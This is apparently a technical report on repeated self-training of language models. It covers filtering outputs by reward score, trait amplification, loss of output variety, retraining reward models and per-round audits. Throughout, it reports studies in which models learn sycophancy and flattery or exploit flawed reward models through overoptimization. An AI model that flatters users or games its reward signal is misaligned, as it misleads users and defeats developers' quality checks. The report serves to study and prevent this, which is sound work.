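Subliminal learning concerns a student that lacks the teacher's trait. If a model already has the trait, training on its own outputs could strengthen it, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and a superstitious belief in luck. They fine-tuned a model on a few examples of a trait, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the fine-tuned model's outputs, and repeated this for several cycles. They did not filter the outputs by score,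 so the experiment shows the effect of imitation alone.

Most traits faded or stayed about the same, some for as many as 20 cycles. The exceptions did not grow reliably. The belief in luck grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create it and sampled 30 or 40 outputs per cycle, but with 26 examples it nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. They also reran one case where the belief in luck had grown and one where sycophancy had grown, changing only the random seeds of the later cycles. The belief in luck grew in none of its ten reruns, and sycophancy grew in five of its ten. When a trait grew, the text usually deteriorated, in one case into rows of lucky emojis.

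Roe and colleagues got a different result when they used direct preference optimization in another set of runs. They always treated the latest model's replies as better than the original model's, and continued training from the latest model instead of a fresh copy. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, often while the text stayed coherent. A reward model that favours a trait creates a similar pressure.

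However, imitation can amplify an existing bias even when no filter favours it. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured a gender gap in how well models identify people's occupations from their biographies. The gap generally widened over repeated training on synthetic text but stayed roughly constant with human-written text. It widened before scores on a general knowledge test had dropped significantly, so a general ability test may not reveal the growing bias.

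### Loss of variety

Filtering can also remove correct approaches from a model's outputs. A right-or-wrong check would preserve the balance between correct approaches if imitation were exact, but real training sets are small samples. If an approach makes up 5% of a model's correct solutions to a problem, there is about a 60% chance that ten kept solutions will not include it. Best-of-n narrows the outputs further by favouring whichever approach scores highest. Most of the kept solutions also come from problems that the model already solves often.

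Researchers often look for this loss with pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves each problem on 10% of attempts. After training, it solves half of the problems on 60% of attempts and the other half on only 0.5%. A developer who measures only average pass@1 would see it triple, from 10% to 30%, and miss that the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 99.9% to 64%.

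Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, observed such a crossover. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote small text-editing programs, an exact checker kept the correct ones, and the model trained on them for two rounds. On the easier of two task sets, the results were:

| Attempts per task | Starting model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
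| 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |

The starting model overtook the trained one at 64 attempts in all four training runs and on both task sets. Yet the training data had become more varied. The average number of different correct programs per solved task had risen from 2.79 to 4.05, so counting distinct solutions in the kept data would have been misleading.

A drop in pass@k also doesn't prove that a model's outputs have become less varied, because pass@k depends only on how often the model succeeds. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics by keeping the shortest correct solution out of eight. Its answers became more varied on all three of the study's measures of variety, while GRPO, the online method, made them less varied. But on hard problems, the filtered model's success rate with one, two or four attempts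 was 3 to 3.5 percentage points lower than the starting model's. GRPO's success rate on those problems did not differ significantly from the starting model's.

It is unclear whether filtering narrows outputs more than online training does. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains models to shorten mathematical proofs, found that expert iteration did better than reinforcement learning with 32 attempts but worse with one. Earlier mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues suggested that filtering does narrow outputs more. The answer probably depends on the task and on which correct solutions the filter keeps.

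The range of the training data also affects how varied a model's outputs are. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of two teacher models, variety in meaning was 62% lower than in the base model. In a version that then trained on a broader mix of sources, it was 38% lower than in the base model. The teachers' outputs were not the model's own, but a filter that keeps mostly one kind of reply could produce similarly narrow data.

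Some of the lost variety is wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues excluded them by measuring variety among correct outputs only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but on a set of programming problems only 38% did. Measuring variety of wording is not enough to find the harmful loss. In story writing, one model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

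### How Llama 2 lost its rhymes

An early production case shows that a model can get worse at a whole skill while its overall results improve. Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model in 2023, using only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until the fourth. It applied best-of-n to the largest model's answers, and up to version 3 it trained each version only on samples from the previous one.

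The model kept improving overall, but version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. *Llama 2* treats this as forgetting and does not establish the cause. The reward model may have given too little weight to rhyme, so that poems with weak rhymes often scored highest and became training examples for the next version. Once most of the samples rhymed badly, the filter would then have had few good ones to choose from.

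The developers then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. They say this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures. They had noticed the problem by reading outputs rather than from a measured score. EvolveSearch used the same remedy in 2025. Old samples can restore a skill only if an earlier version had it and the filter kept examples of it.

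## Retraining the reward model and choosing where each round starts

Adding old samples to the training data can restore a lost skill, but it can't correct a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong replies. The standard remedy is to have people compare pairs of replies from the current model, retrain the reward model on their choices, and filter again. Meta did this for its character model. The reward model's accuracy dropped on each new batch of comparisons and recovered once that batch was added to its training data.

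### How new comparisons correct a shared error

Suppose again that 5% of the base model's replies are flattering, and that a developer collects 1,000 comparisons between random pairs of them. Exactly one reply is flattering in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs, so about 95 comparisons provide evidence about flattery. The flattering reply wins 63 of these, because the base model flatters mostly in its more thorough answers. A reward model that credits the flattery for these wins gives it a bonus of

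ln(63 / 32) = 0.68 points

Under soft selection, each round multiplies an output's odds by e to the power of its score, so this bonus nearly doubles the ratio of flattering to other replies each time. After three rounds, about 30% of replies are flattering. Suppose the model has generalized the habit by then and also flatters users in its ordinary answers.

Flattery and thoroughness are correlated in the base model's replies but no longer in the current model's, so collecting more comparisons of base-model replies would not reveal the mistake. In 42% of pairs of the current model's replies, exactly one reply is flattering, so 1,000 new comparisons would include about 420 that provide evidence about flattery. Suppose people choose the flattering reply in 168 of those, or 40%.

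| Comparisons used for training | Flattering reply wins | Bonus for flattery | Flattering share after one more round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | 63 of 95 | +0.68 | 46% |
| Old and new | 231 of 515 | −0.21 | 26% |
| New only | 168 of 420 | −0.41 | 22% |

The old reward model mistakenly favored flattery, which made flattering replies common. The new comparisons therefore include enough of these replies to outweigh the old comparisons when the reward model is trained on both sets. Training on the new comparisons alone corrects the error fastest, but it discards whatever else the old ones taught the reward model. Neither option works if the annotators themselves enjoy flattery, because their choices would then teach the reward model to keep favoring it.

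A developer who knows about an error can collect comparisons that target it. Meta's character model often answered Hindi messages in English, and the reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. Nie and colleagues collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model, and also built new training data from failures in live traffic. On a hard test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Nie and colleagues don't say how much of the drop came from the corrected reward model.

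### Four iterations with retrained reward models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They started with a 410-million-parameter language model that they had fine-tuned on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset and benchmark for simulating human feedback. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human annotators. Each of the four iterations had the same steps:

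1. The current language model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model picked the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model on the comparisons, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others.
4. They trained the language model against it with 6,000 steps of PPO.

They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and measured gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions.

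Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all iterations worked best, most clearly when the language model had moved between 50 and 200 nats from its starting point. Beyond about 200 nats, the first iteration's model dropped below zero on the gold score, while models from the fourth iteration stayed above zero whichever comparisons the researchers had used.

Part of this improvement came from fresh comparisons. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first iteration's reward model, yet it led to much better results. Pooling also supplied more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth iteration. When the researchers sampled from all the batches but kept the total constant, the results were only slightly better than with the latest batch alone. Most of pooling's advantage therefore probably came from the larger number of comparisons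 rather than from their coverage of earlier models. However, with pooling, training the reward model takes more compute at every iteration.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging either the scores or the parameters of all the reward models so far was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, by the fourth iteration, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results of pooling.

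Gains flattened after three iterations for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after four with every method. The researchers also put the reward-model scores and gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every iteration, the two distributions moved apart again at large distances from the starting model. The average scores did not fully show this, so a developer who tracks only averages could miss errors among the highest-scoring replies, which are the ones a filter keeps.

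These experiments used PPO, so they apply to filtering only by analogy. PPO can move a model hundreds of nats from its starting point, whereas six rounds of best-of-4 move it 7.3 nats in theory. Differences that appeared between 50 and 200 nats could be much smaller under mild filtering. The simulation also used an annotator whose judgement defined true quality for every comparison, so it could not test the effect of annotator errors.

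### Continuing, restarting or interpolating

Retraining the reward model changes what the next round selects, but the developer must also choose which model to fine-tune on the selected outputs. Continuing from the latest version keeps everything earlier rounds taught it, including any damage. Restarting from the base model discards those changes and relies on the training data to teach the useful ones again. A compromise is to start from a weighted average of two sets of parameters:

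next start = (1 − η) × (this round's start) + η × (this round's result)

With η = 1 this is the same as continuing, and with η = 0 every round starts from the base model. Suppose each round of training moves one parameter by one unit in the same direction. After four rounds, the parameter is 4 units from its original value if the developer continues each time, 2.5 units if η is 0.5, and 1 unit if the developer restarts.

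In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting from the initial fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. Models that continued from the previous iteration overoptimized again in the second iteration and did not recover, even though each iteration used a new reward model. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth iteration. Restarted models whose reward models trained on the same mix of comparisons improved every time. The researchers attribute the difference to prolonged training, which had left the continued models' outputs less varied. Less varied outputs are less likely to include better replies for an improved reward model to reward.

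Interpolation gave steady improvements on average, and the larger reward model helped it considerably. However, it could not recover the runs that had overoptimized most, and it did not catch up with restarting within four iterations. Wolf and colleagues suspect it might catch up if it ran for more iterations, because restarting limits how far the model can improve.

The most direct evidence about where to start each round of filtering comes from the ReST-EM experiments on programming problems, where continuing from the last model did much worse on a separate benchmark than restarting from the base model. Restarting also seems to be common. *SIRI* (2025) describes the usual iterative method as generating data with the current model and fine-tuning the base model on it.

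#### What a restart leaves in place

A restart removes the drift in the parameters, but later versions of the model still influence the data. Suppose the current model flatters in 30% of its replies and the filter raises that to 46% in the kept data. If fine-tuning reproduces the kept data exactly, the next model will flatter in 46% of its replies, whichever parameters training started from.

The starting point matters when fine-tuning closes only part of the gap between the starting model and the kept data, where the share is 46%. If it closes half the gap, continuing from the current model raises the share from 30% to 38%. Restarting from the base model raises it from 5% to about 26%, which is lower than the 30% before the round.

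Suppose the developer restarts from the base model each round, and training closes half the gap between the base model's share of flattery and the share in the kept data. The result is the average of the two shares, as with exact fine-tuning on 50% base-model data, so over many rounds flattery again levels off at 17%. If the developer continues from the latest model instead, flattery keeps rising towards 100%. Restarting also holds back useful changes, as mixing in base-model data does. Training for longer on the kept data makes restarting less effective at limiting either kind of change.

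Many developers restart on the accumulated data from every round, not just the latest, which also slows the build-up. With exact fine-tuning, equal amounts of data from each round and the usual doubling of flattery's odds, three rounds on accumulated data bring the flattering share to 17%, compared with 30% when training only on the newest data. The share still rises every round, and replies that an earlier reward model kept by mistake stay in the training set. The developer can deal with those by rescoring all the stored replies each time the reward model is retrained. A reply that passed because of the flattery bonus may then fail, and one that the old reward model rejected may pass, provided the developer stored it.

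#### Moving the reference model

Training methods that explicitly penalize a model for moving away from a reference model also require choosing whether to replace the reference each round. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed this choice in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* for identity preference optimization, a method that learns directly from comparisons while staying close to a reference. One update multiplies each reply's probability under the reference by e^(β × win rate), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The win rate is how often people prefer the reply to one drawn from the sampling distribution, and a larger β allows bigger changes.

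Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, A and B, people prefer A 70% of the time, and β is 2. A's win rate is always 0.2 higher than B's, so each update makes A's odds e^0.4, or about 1.49, times its odds under the reference. If the reference gives both replies equal probability and never changes, A's probability is 60% after one round and stays there. If the latest model becomes the reference each time, A's probability reaches 98% after ten rounds, even though people still prefer B 30% of the time.

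The paper proves that such loops can collapse onto extreme solutions when preferences are consistent, and can oscillate when they are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Other settings guarantee stability. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, so starting each round from the base model is not equivalent to keeping a fixed reference.

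### Getting more from old comparisons

Collecting new comparisons takes time and money, so some researchers have adapted the reward model to the current language model using existing ones. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, introduced Filtered Reward Fine-Tuning, which filters the reward model's training data. They pause the language model's training, have it respond to the prompts in an old set of comparisons, and measure how similar in style its responses are to the stored ones. They then fine-tune the reward model on the 2,000 comparisons most similar to the current outputs and resume training the language model.

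They tested this with GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) for two iterations of PPO. They tried four selection rules, which differed in whether the preferred response, the rejected response or both had to be similar. Between 51% and 71% of the selected prompts were the same in both iterations, so the selection changed with the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which of two models gave the more helpful answer to each of 1,000 prompts. The models trained using the four rules won 50% to 56% of the time after one iteration and 53% to 59% after two, against a model whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random comparisons.

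After one iteration, all four versions lost to a model whose reward model was trained on 75,000 comparisons. After the second, two of them beat it 55% of the time. The version that did best against the smaller baseline won only 41% of the time against this larger one, which suggests these figures are too noisy to identify the best selection rule. The idea is promising when computing time is scarce, but the experiment is small and has no human judgements.

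Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the existing comparisons, using importance weights instead of a cut-off. The weights correct for the difference between the language model that produced the responses and the current one. Ackermann et al. report significantly better results than standard methods on summarization and chatbot datasets, without new labels or samples.

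Both methods depend on what the old comparisons contain. In the flattery example, the reward model needs training comparisons that include flattery in ordinary answers. If a few old comparisons do, selecting or reweighting them could correct the bonus, although a handful of human choices would then have a large influence. If none do, the developer has to collect new comparisons.

### When the reward model learns only from what it selected

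New comparisons can also miss the reward model's mistakes, depending on which replies annotators see. A developer might collect comparisons only among replies that passed the filter, since the next model will imitate those. Annotators can then catch replies that the reward model overrates, but not those it underrates and filters out, because they never see them.

Suppose the current model produces 10,000 replies, of which 500 bluntly correct a user's mistake. These corrections are as good as the other replies, but the reward model scores them 1.5 points too low. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a tenth of the other replies pass, the filter keeps about 950 of those and one or two blunt corrections. Comparisons among the kept replies provide almost no evidence about bluntness, so retraining the reward model on them is unlikely to correct this error. The next language model produces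 fewer blunt corrections, which leaves even less evidence in the following round.

Labelling some rejected replies breaks this circle. A random sample of 500 rejected replies contains about 28 blunt corrections, which annotators compare with typical replies to the same prompts. Because the corrections score 1.5 points lower, the reward model predicts that they will win 18% of the time, or about 5 of the 28 comparisons. If they actually win about 14, the developer can see the error, and the retrained reward model can begin to correct it. The sample needs to be random, or at least not chosen by score, because the rejected replies that came closest to passing would include few of the most underrated ones.

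Treating the filter's decisions as labels, with kept replies marked good and rejected ones bad, would be even worse. A reward model trained on those labels learns to reproduce the old reward model's decisions, including the mistakes, and may become more confident about them.

Even accurate labels may not be enough if they cover only recent outputs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how retraining can repeatedly correct the reward model too late. The language model moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining corrects those scores, but by then the language model has moved to other kinds of output for which the reward model has little data, and the process repeats.

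They demonstrated this in a small simulation where each output was a point in ten-dimensional space and true quality was highest at one location. The reward model was a small neural network that learned from the true quality of five new points per iteration, for 4,000 iterations. When it trained only on the most recent 1, 50 or 500 points, its errors often kept the outputs away from the best location. When it trained on every point so far, the outputs came close to it. A larger network trained on only the latest 50 points also mostly solved the problem. The benefit of training on every point agrees with the benefit of pooling in the PPO experiments, although the mechanism may differ, since a neural network this small can't represent the true quality everywhere at once.

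Gauthier and colleagues also propose changing the filter itself. Their analysis shows that a model optimized with future retraining in mind would add a correction to each score, which penalizes replies that the reward model overrates and favours those it underrates. The developer doesn't know the true quality, but can look at how retraining changed the score. In its simplest form, the adjusted score is

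new score + γ × (new score − previous score)

where γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose reply A scores 2.0 now and scored 2.6 before retraining, while reply B went from 1.8 to 1.9. An ordinary filter keeps A. With γ = 1, A's adjusted score is 1.4 and B's is 2.0, so the filter keeps B. The falling score suggests that the reward model used to overrate replies like A and may not have finished correcting itself.

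They tested a version of this for comparisons on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. This experiment used best-of-8 fine-tuning, which is closer to the procedure this report covers than the PPO experiments are. At each of 500 steps, they fine-tuned the model on the winning response and trained the last layer of the reward model on a comparison between that response and one from a frozen model. They did not train the reward model on the seven losing responses. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, a judge model rated the adjusted filter's answer better on 242 questions and the ordinary filter's better on 201, with 374 ties.

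That is a small advantage from a single training run. A second version did better, winning 63% of the decided comparisons, but it used the simulated annotator's judgements of all eight responses to choose one. A real developer would have to pay for those judgements, and the extra information about rejected responses may partly explain the result. The simulated annotator also favoured text to which a frozen copy of the starting model assigned high probability, which is a poor substitute for human judgement.

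### When users provide the labels

Retraining on user reactions is cheaper than hiring annotators, and new reactions automatically cover the current model's replies. But reactions exist only for replies that users received, and they reflect what users like. If users reward a harmful habit, more reactions train the reward model to give that habit high scores more consistently.

Han and colleagues tried to stop their heart-reaction classifier from penalizing justified refusals by using a small safety classifier to remove misleading examples. This barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements.

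In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) corrected the labels instead. They built a reward model from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 user messages that followed a chatbot's reply, about 82% expressed no clear opinion of the reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Another language model sorted the messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers searched the neutral messages for hidden approval and left out those that remained neutral, which gave about 186,000 labelled replies.

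To get more positive examples, they counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of approval. This is a reasonable guess, but a user may also ask a follow-up question because the reply was incomplete. In a training loop, a filter that relied on this label could favour incomplete replies.

Users also reacted negatively when a chatbot correctly refused a request. The researchers had a language model look for such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. With the corrected labels, the 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on test pairs where refusing was right. But it now scored refusals too highly, and its accuracy on pairs where the request was harmless fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

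More uncorrected reactions would not have solved this, because the users' objections were part of the labels. The correction had to come from a judge that did not treat the user's approval as the answer. Testing needs such a judge too. Peng and colleagues showed that their scores separated well-received from badly received replies across different conversations better than conventional reward models did, which is useful for filtering logs. But they labeled the test set with the same kind of user feedback, so that test can't show where users approve of the wrong thing.

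With the same amount of data, reward models trained on reactions from ten times as many users were consistently more accurate. This advantage could shrink over repeated rounds if a model's habits drive some users away. Peng and colleagues did not test this, because they kept their reward model fixed and left retraining it on new interactions to future work. A developer who retrains on reactions can reduce this risk by having annotators judge a random sample of replies in every round, including replies that got no reaction and candidates that the filter rejected.

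## Checking each round and deciding when to stop

In each round, someone has to approve the kept outputs before training and the new model before its release. They can't rely on the reward model's score for either decision, because the filter selects for high scores whether or not the outputs are good. Most useful checks need people to judge a few hundred outputs.

### Auditing the kept outputs

The approver first draws a random sample of the kept outputs and has people judge each one without seeing its score. If a share p of the kept outputs is bad, a sample of 300 has a (1 − p)^300 chance of containing no bad ones, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. A sample of 300 with no bad outputs therefore puts the bad share below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. One bad output in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise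 it to 2.1%.

A limit of 1% still allows 1,000 bad replies among the chat service's 100,000 kept ones. If these are unrelated mistakes, the model will probably learn little from them, but it could learn a fault they all share, so the approver should read the bad replies as well as count them. In Kongsilp's experiments with very small models, a single accepted failure could ruin a run.

A single sample of the whole kept set can miss problems in a small topic. If small talk makes up 96% of the kept set, 300 random items include only about 12 medical replies. Even if all 12 are good, up to 22% of the kept medical replies could be bad. If a separate sample of 300 medical replies were all good, that limit would fall to 1%. Annotators also miss some faults. If they catch only 80% of bad items and find none in a sample of 300, the limit is about 1.2%.

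The approver can also estimate how much the round is likely to help. People rate a random sample of kept outputs and another from the whole scored batch. If the fine-tuned model matched the distribution of kept outputs exactly, the difference between the two average ratings would be the round's gain in quality. With 400 ratings in each sample and a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin on that difference is 0.14 points. If the difference is smaller than the margin, there is no clear evidence that the round will help. The approver should compare ratings within each topic, since a filter can raise the average just by favoring outputs from easier prompts.

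The developer can use the same log to preview later rounds. Keeping the top tenth for three rounds selects roughly the top thousandth of the base model's replies, and a log of a million base-model replies already contains 1,000 of those. If people judge 300 of them and find many flattering or empty, the developer learns before any training what the reward model would favour by the third round. The preview can't show habits that the base model never had.

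### Comparing kept and rejected outputs

Reading samples is a poor way to catch habits that look harmless in any single reply, so the approver also needs to compare how often each feature appears in kept and rejected replies. Suppose the filter keeps one reply in ten, and 9.5% of kept replies flatter the user, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. Flattering replies are then twice as likely to be kept as other replies. In the earlier example, that advantage raised flattery from 5% to 63% of replies in five rounds.

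Length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness are good features to check first. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges on all five. They had a language model rewrite a reply to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had the rewriter's style. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on vagueness and jargon. Both the reward models and people strongly favoured lists.

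Comparing the scores of a reply and a rewritten version of it can help explain why kept and rejected outputs differ. Long replies may pass more often because they are more thorough, which is fine, or because the reward model gives higher scores for length alone. If padding a reply without adding information raises its score, the reward model is flawed. The approver should also track refusals, which reward models trained on user reactions tend to score too low.

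OpenAI used a comparison of this kind to trace why its models overused the word "goblin". *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

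OpenAI knew which words to search for because users and staff had complained. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for features that nobody has listed by generating possible explanations for a reward model's preferences and testing them on altered responses. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it found six candidate faults, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. People still have to decide which of these are faults, because a numerical estimate of uncertainty can be useful.

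### Comparing the score with independent measures

After training, the approver compares the filtering score with measures that the filter didn't use. A score that rises from one version to the next while an independent measure falls is a warning sign. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses this as its working signal of overoptimization, but notes that it misses cases where the model has exploited the reward model from the beginning or where the score rises while quality stays the same.

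*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a recent example from reinforcement learning, in which the training score came from a checklist of criteria. On medical questions, the training score and an independent score rose together until about step 240. The independent score then began to fall from its peak of 31.2%, while the training score kept rising, to 72%. By step 600 the gap had widened from 29 to 44 points, mostly because the training score rose. On science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak.

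The gap between reward-model score and true quality is a poor reason to stop on its own, because it can widen while both improve, and it depends on the units of each measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) converts between the units with a factor fitted early in training, on the assumption that score and quality move together at that stage. Suppose the first round raises the score by 1 point and quality by 0.5, so each point of quality corresponds to 2 points of score. After the second round, the total gains are 1.8 and 0.6. The gap is 1.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.6 points, so the score is becoming less informative even though quality is still rising. If the first round was already exploiting the reward model, the conversion factor will hide that.

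*Better Call Reward* also tracks the correlation between the score and true quality over recent outputs. A fall towards zero suggests trouble, but filtering can also lower the correlation by making the outputs more alike.

A second reward model takes little compute to run as a check, but it may share the first one's errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the same comparisons, starting from five language models that differed only in their pretraining random seed. They then picked the best of n responses with one reward model and scored the winners with the others. Reward models that started from the same pretrained model as the first gave the winners higher scores than those that didn't. In their reinforcement learning runs, overoptimization also appeared smaller when measured with a larger evaluator trained on the same comparisons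 than with a language model that wasn't trained on them. A second reward model should therefore start from a different pretrained model and be trained on different comparisons.

Using a general-purpose language model as the judge instead of the reward model doesn't remove the bias toward flattery. The judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues preferred the flattering version of a reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

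Human side-by-side ratings don't share these errors, but they need large samples. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons, so a test with 200 would be almost useless for detecting differences as small as those between versions of Meta's character model. Raters can also miss factual mistakes that are stated confidently.

Checked tasks reveal those mistakes only in the skills and formats they cover. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who used only that test would have seen no harm. Training without the penalty caused neither the overconfidence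 nor the loss of accuracy.

This experiment also shows why correcting a reward model calls for new checks. Removing its preference for length can push selection towards another feature it overrates. Lamparth and colleagues proved that on a fixed set of old outputs, a successful correction can look identical to one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every output. So the approver has to measure several features on the new model's own outputs. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem.

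A controlled trial with users covers the real mix of prompts, but it measures what users do and like, so it can miss a problem such as GPT-4o's flattery. A good result can support a release if the other measures agree, but it can't outweigh a clear decline in human ratings of accuracy.

### Keeping a running total of selection

Each round can pass its own checks while the total selection since the base model becomes dangerous, so the approver needs a record of the total. This total is the product of every round's n for best-of-n, or of every round's keep rate for a top-fraction rule.

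To set a budget, the developer can measure how much selection the reward model supports before the first round. For example, the base model writes 256 replies to each of 300 prompts. For each prompt, people rate the highest-scoring reply among the first 4, the first 16, the first 64 and all 256. This takes 76,800 generated replies but at most 1,200 ratings. In the invented curve used earlier, quality peaks near best-of-147. A budget equivalent to best-of-64 leaves some room for error and still gives 99% of the possible gain.

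| Round | Filter | Equivalent single round | KL from base (nats) | Selection left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-8 | best-of-8 | 1.20 | factor of 8 |
| 2 | best-of-4 | best-of-32 | 2.50 | factor of 2 |
| 3 | best-of-2 | best-of-64 | 3.17 | none |

Three rounds of best-of-4 would use the same budget, but starting with a stronger filter makes the steps smaller near the limit, where the developer most needs the chance to stop. A top-fraction rule with the same 3.17-nat budget could keep 4.2% of outputs in total, or about 35% in each of three rounds.

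The record should include selection that happens outside the filter. If the service generates four replies to each user and shows the highest-scoring one, it applies another best-of-4 selection with the same reward model. Choosing among several trained versions by their average score adds some selection too. Restarting from the base model's weights doesn't reset the total. After retraining the reward model, the developer can start a second total but should keep the old one, in case the two reward models share errors.

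The total assumes that the new model imitates the kept outputs exactly, so the approver should compare it with the new model's measured KL divergence from the base model, which the developer can estimate from a sample of the new model's replies. If the measured divergence is smaller than planned, the model usually copied the kept outputs only partly. If it is larger, training changed something besides what the filter selected, and the approver should find out what before continuing.

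### Selecting less sharply

A developer who is close to the limit can soften the filter instead of stopping. Soft best-of-n draws n replies and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0, all n replies are equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If four replies score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the method picks the top one 64% of the time with λ = 1 and 46% with λ = 0.5.

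Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune to choose λ. It uses responses with both a reward-model score and a true quality rating to find the setting at which stronger selection stops raising quality. In one test, they used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made quality fall as the score rose among the top-scoring 5%. From about n = 50, soft selection with the best λ gave roughly 10% higher quality than best-of-n. In tests of reward models with 44 million parameters, with a larger reward model as the standard of quality, soft selection reached peak quality and avoided the decline that followed. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the best λ was zero, which means no filtering.

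They also propose best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of candidates for each prompt to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. It has one setting to tune instead of two, and for uniformly distributed scores its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. Both methods need true quality ratings for calibration, and the tests applied selection only once, without fine-tuning. The effect of soft selection adds up over rounds, so if calibration on the base model gives λ = 2, a developer planning four rounds should use about 0.5 in each, assuming many candidates per prompt and a fixed score scale.

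#### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models and combines the results. Suppose five reward models give one reply scores of 3, 3, −1, 3 and 2, and all give another reply 1.8. The first reply has the higher average, 2.0. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers its score to 0.45 but leaves the second reply's at 1.8, so the filter keeps the second. Before combining scores this way, the developer must correct for the arbitrary constant that each reward model can add to all its scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by training each reward model so that its scores for the two replies in a comparison sum to nearly zero.

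In one study, the largest single reward models on a summarization task picked summaries that beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging five reward models built on the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and using five separately pretrained models raised it to 90%. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and the ensembles still missed errors that their members shared. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers used a list format, versus 8% in the comparison data, and summaries doubled in length. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) later found the same limit. An ensemble made the reward smoother, but prolonged training still raised the reward while accuracy on school mathematics fell.

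*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a learned estimate of uncertainty from the score, so an unfamiliar reply needs a higher score to be selected. This avoids running an ensemble, but it can't catch the reward model's confident errors on familiar replies.

#### Abstaining when the score is uncertain

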